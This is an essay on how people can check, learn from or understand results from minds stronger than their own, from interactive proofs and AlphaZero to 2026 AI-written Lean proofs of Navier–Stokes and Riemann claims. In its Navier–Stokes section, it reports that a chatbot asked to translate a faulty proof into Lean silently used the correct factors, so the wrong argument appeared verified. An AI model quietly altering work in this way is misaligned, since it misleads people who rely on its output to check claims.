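Someone who can't follow another mind's reasoning may still be able to check its results. In 1903, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole silently multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. The answer was 2^67 − 1, which Marin Mersenne had listed as prime in 1644. Cole later said finding the factors had taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone in the audience could have checked them within an hour.

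Cole's story shows that predicting, finding, checking and understanding a result are different abilities. His colleagues hadn't found the factors, so they couldn't have predicted what he would write, but they could easily check the factors by multiplying them. The multiplication shows that the number has these factors, but not why it has these and not others. A mind might exceed us in any of these abilities, so someone who calls its thoughts "beyond us" should explain which one we would lack.

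### Predicting a stronger player

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers who tried to imagine the future had run into an "opaque wall", because they couldn't describe what minds greater than their own would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, developed the point with chess, arguing that you can't predict all the moves of a player stronger than you. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted move in each position.

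The argument is sound, but a weaker player can still predict many moves, such as the obvious recapture of a queen. Unpredictability isn't a sign of strength either, since grandmasters can't foresee every blunder a beginner will make, and nobody can predict the moves of a player who chooses them by rolling dice.

Yudkowsky also stresses that we can often predict who will win without being able to predict how. Chess players do this with the rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

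E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99. The weaker player can do this calculation without knowing anything about how the stronger one thinks.

The formula works because both players have a long record of games and both want to win. It would fail badly if the stronger player decided to lose. Similarly, we might confidently predict that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, but we could use this to predict what would happen only if we knew what it wanted.

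### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

Cole's factors were easy to check because multiplication is easy. Some claims have no known short proof of this kind, but a weak checker can still test them by asking a much stronger prover the right questions.

A standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if we can rename the dots of one so that it matches the other exactly. To show that two graphs are the same, a prover can simply give the new names. It is much harder to show that they differ, because two graphs with 1,000 dots each have about 10^2567 possible ways to match up their dots, and every one of them has to fail. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found a way for a prover to convince someone who can't search through them:

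1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The checker renames its dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover has to name the graph that the checker started from.

If the graphs differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell which one the checker chose. If they are the same, the renamed copy could equally have come from either, so the prover can only guess. A prover who falsely claims they differ therefore has a 1/2 chance of passing each round and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20 rounds. You could use the same test on a friend who claims to taste the difference between two brands of cola, even if they taste identical to you.

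By the end, the checker has excellent evidence that the graphs differ but has learned nothing about where the difference lies.

### From graphs to a general theorem

Building on work by Carsten Lund and colleagues, Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that this kind of questioning works for every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long the computer takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a checker whose time grows only polynomially with the length of the question.

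The main trick is to turn logic into algebra. Suppose a prover makes a claim about how many settings of two yes-or-no variables satisfy the rule "x or y". If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the expression x + y − xy equals 1 when the rule holds and 0 when it doesn't. Its values for all four settings add up to 3, the correct count.

Now suppose the prover falsely claims that the count is 4. The checker asks for a formula in x alone that gives the total over both values of y. The true formula is x + 1, and its values for x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. The prover needs values that add up to 4, so it has to send a false formula, such as 2x + 1. The checker then picks a random number for x, such as 10. The prover's formula gives 21, but the checker works out the true total over y and gets 11, which exposes the lie. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie would have gone undetected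 only if the checker had picked 0.

With 1,000 variables, the checker fixes one variable per round and can evaluate the expression directly after the last round. A false formula and the true one may be curves that cross at several points, but if the checker picks values at random from an enormous range, it will almost certainly catch a false claim. The checker goes through 1,000 rounds instead of computing a sum over 10^301 settings, although the prover still has to do the hard computation.

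In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that a weak checker could verify even that a program eventually stops, however long it runs, by questioning two provers that share entangled particles but can't communicate. So if minds could solve the halting problem, two of them could in principle give us convincing evidence that a particular program stops, without our running it.

These methods all require the claim to be stated exactly in a formal language. We can do this for "this graph differs from that one", but nobody knows how to write "this plan would make people's lives better" as a formula. If a superintelligence proved that its plan satisfied some formula we had written, we would still have to decide whether the formula captured what we cared about.

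### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

Learning a result is harder than checking it. The best evidence that people can learn superhuman concepts comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues tried to extract concepts from the program and teach them to people.

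Researchers looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated the sequences of moves it preferred from weaker ones. They tested whether a concept could be taught by training an earlier version of the program on positions that showed the concept, then checking whether that version improved on new ones. They tested whether the concept was new by comparing AlphaZero's games with human games, and kept the directions that fitted AlphaZero's games better.

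Four leading grandmasters then took part in three stages. They first looked for the best move in a set of positions. Next, they saw the same positions with AlphaZero's recommended lines, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four agreed with AlphaZero more often in the last stage than in the first, although some improved much more than others.

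This is encouraging but weak evidence. All four grandmasters had the lesson, so there was no control group to show how much they would have improved from practice alone. With only four people and a small set of positions, luck could also account for much of the improvement. And because the researchers had already thrown out concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, we can't tell from the study what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

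It does show how teaching might work when nobody can put a concept into words. If the grandmasters learned something new, it was a xeno-representation only in the weak sense that people had no adequate concept of it yet. The board game Go provides similar evidence on a much larger scale. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported on more than 5.8 million moves that professionals had made between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made markedly better decisions and tried more new moves. Some may have memorised the programs' openings, but some of the improvement was in moves that nobody had played before.

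### Perfect play without a reason

Endgame tablebases are a much harder case. A tablebase is a table that gives the result of every chess position with only a few pieces, along with the moves that achieve it. A program builds one by starting with all the checkmates and working backwards. A position is a win in one if some move leads to checkmate, and a loss in one if every move allows the opponent a win in one. The program repeats this until it has classified every position. Tables for up to seven pieces, counting the kings, cover more than 400 trillion positions.

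In one of these positions, the stronger side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence. For most of those moves, even strong players can't see any progress. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said of similar endings that a grandmaster would play them no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. The table can show that every other move is worse, but often nobody can state a rule for finding the right one.

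People can learn some tablebase play. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could win with king and queen against a computer that had king and rook and a complete table of the ending. He failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allowed. After studying the ending, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move. But a table for three or four pieces is tiny compared with one for seven, and quite possibly no amount of study would make the 549-move win intelligible.

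Tablebases also show that a short description isn't always a useful one. The program that makes the table takes up a few pages, and a chess player can understand how it works in ten minutes, but someone would have to work through an enormous number of positions to get the right move from it. So a defender of transcendent minds should consider mainly whether people can use a mind's description quickly enough to think with it, and not just whether the description is short.

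A tablebase's moves come close to meeting Yampolskiy's definition of an incomprehensible decision even though a tablebase isn't a mind, so baffling moves alone are not evidence of deep thought.

### Hundreds of proofs at once

In chess, people test a machine's ideas by playing against it. In mathematics they can use a stricter test, which is to translate a proof into Lean and have a computer check every step. Computer checking became urgent in 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs faster than mathematicians could read them.

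On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single AI agent responding to a single prompt produced nearly all of them.

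The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean version at that point. Human readers had to check the rest, and 719 research papers would keep many specialists busy for years.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the famous problems that the manuscripts claim to solve. One claim is that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The full Riemann hypothesis implies this, and a proof of it appeared six weeks later. If that proof is correct, the claim is true even if the manuscript's own argument contains a mistake.

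### The Navier–Stokes problem

The same gap between a true statement and a good argument caused trouble over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions must stay smooth or its speed could become infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an internal system had proved that the speed could become infinite. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution after 88 hours, and that putting it into Lean took another 17. The result allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, as two of the official versions of the problem do.

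Mathematicians had good reason to think the theorem was true, but two weeks later they had learned little from the solution, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*.

Then Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the paper that came with it. They begin with a simple example of how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked a chatbot to translate a bad proof of this into Lean. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot quietly used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might have concluded that the original argument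 was right.

One step in OpenAI's paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean proof needs five, so it establishes something weaker by a different route. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check therefore gives no assurance that the paper is right, though they don't claim it is wrong. They also argue that no program could always resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing, and that the general problem is harder than the halting problem. That rules out a perfect translator for every text, but people can still check a particular paper line by line.

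Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, still thinks the Lean code contains a genuine solution. OpenAI said its models might have found two separate proofs. If so, a computer has checked one proof, and people can read the other but don't yet know whether it is correct.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a 79-page paper arguing for a stronger claim, that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, the proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released, and nobody outside the team had reported checking it. The earlier result, which includes an outside force, therefore has much better support.

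### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of 1/2. This limits how much the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

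Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. A person who read a line every ten seconds, without stopping to sleep, would need more than five years to get through the code. Dozens of people ran it through checking programs instead, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities declared it correct. (Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean.)

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four reasons for trusting the result. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. The code compiled without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved that statement and not an easier one. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

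The last reason matters because any one checker might have a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the part of Lean that checks each step is a small, rigid program, unlike the AI model that wrote the proof, and that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. This lets a weak checker verify a strong prover's work. Each line of code has to follow from what came before, whether Claude might have reached it by an argument, a guess or something we have no name for.

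Alpöge didn't fully understand what he had published. He had chosen the general approach, and Claude then supplied key steps in mathematics that he hadn't mastered. One step was choosing the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts. According to Alpöge's note, which thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude suggested √X for a sum of length X. Alpöge gives this as one of tens of suggestions that left him in awe. It fits in a single line, so an idea can be very hard to find but easy to state once found.

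### From a correct proof to one that people understand

The mathematician Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, written under the name Persiflage (2026). He argued that a proof and its author's understanding of it are now "two quite different things", and asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. Using Daniel Litt's image of a library that contains every possible book, he said Alpöge had found the right one and everyone could now try to read it.

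One reader replied under Calegari's post that nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups either, and mathematicians accept that. The comparison is useful, but many people wrote that proof in pieces over several decades, and at least one author understood each piece. When Alpöge's code appeared, it had parts that no human had followed.

Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the shorter version also passed independent checks. Someone reading it nonstop could finish in about nine days. Much of the original was clutter, and Alpöge himself said that his code was "full of garbage", so its length was a poor guide to how difficult the ideas were.

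Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has gone further and set out the central argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, his account connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects divisible by so much that they would have to be large, then show that they can't be. His longer draft, written with the help of several AI models, ran to 265 pages in late November and still lacked readable proofs of some intermediate results. Other versions, also written largely with AI help, ran to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. No human reviewer had independently gone through a complete version.

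Whether Rubinstein already understands the proof depends on what understanding is. An essay in Boston Review describes two answers from philosophers. The first is that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it, and a 15-step outline is a large part of that. The second is that it means having the abilities that let someone carry out the reasoning successfully, so a mathematician would have to be able to fill in the gaps or adapt the method to a new problem without asking Claude how. The second standard is better for our purposes, because anyone can memorise an outline.

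People may come to understand the proof completely, but they might also have been able to find it themselves. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof with AI's help. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though he says it isn't finished and Calegari doubts it will work. Alpöge expects someone to find a much simpler route. All of this is consistent with a machine reaching the answer decades before we would have, which is impressive but is only a difference in speed.

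If a theorem were truly closed to us, its proof would pass every check, but no one could shorten it or divide it into steps that people could follow, even after generations of work. The 549-move checkmate may already be a small example. The Riemann proof isn't one so far, since it was shortened by more than 99 per cent in its first week.

Most subjects have no proof checker like Lean. The Hindustan Times article on science and understanding warns that in medicine, software can't certify an answer that nobody can explain. Doctors can still test such an answer. Surgeons in the 1840s could see that patients given ether slept through operations, long before anyone had a good theory of how it worked. But a trial checks only the effects that people think to measure and have time to observe.
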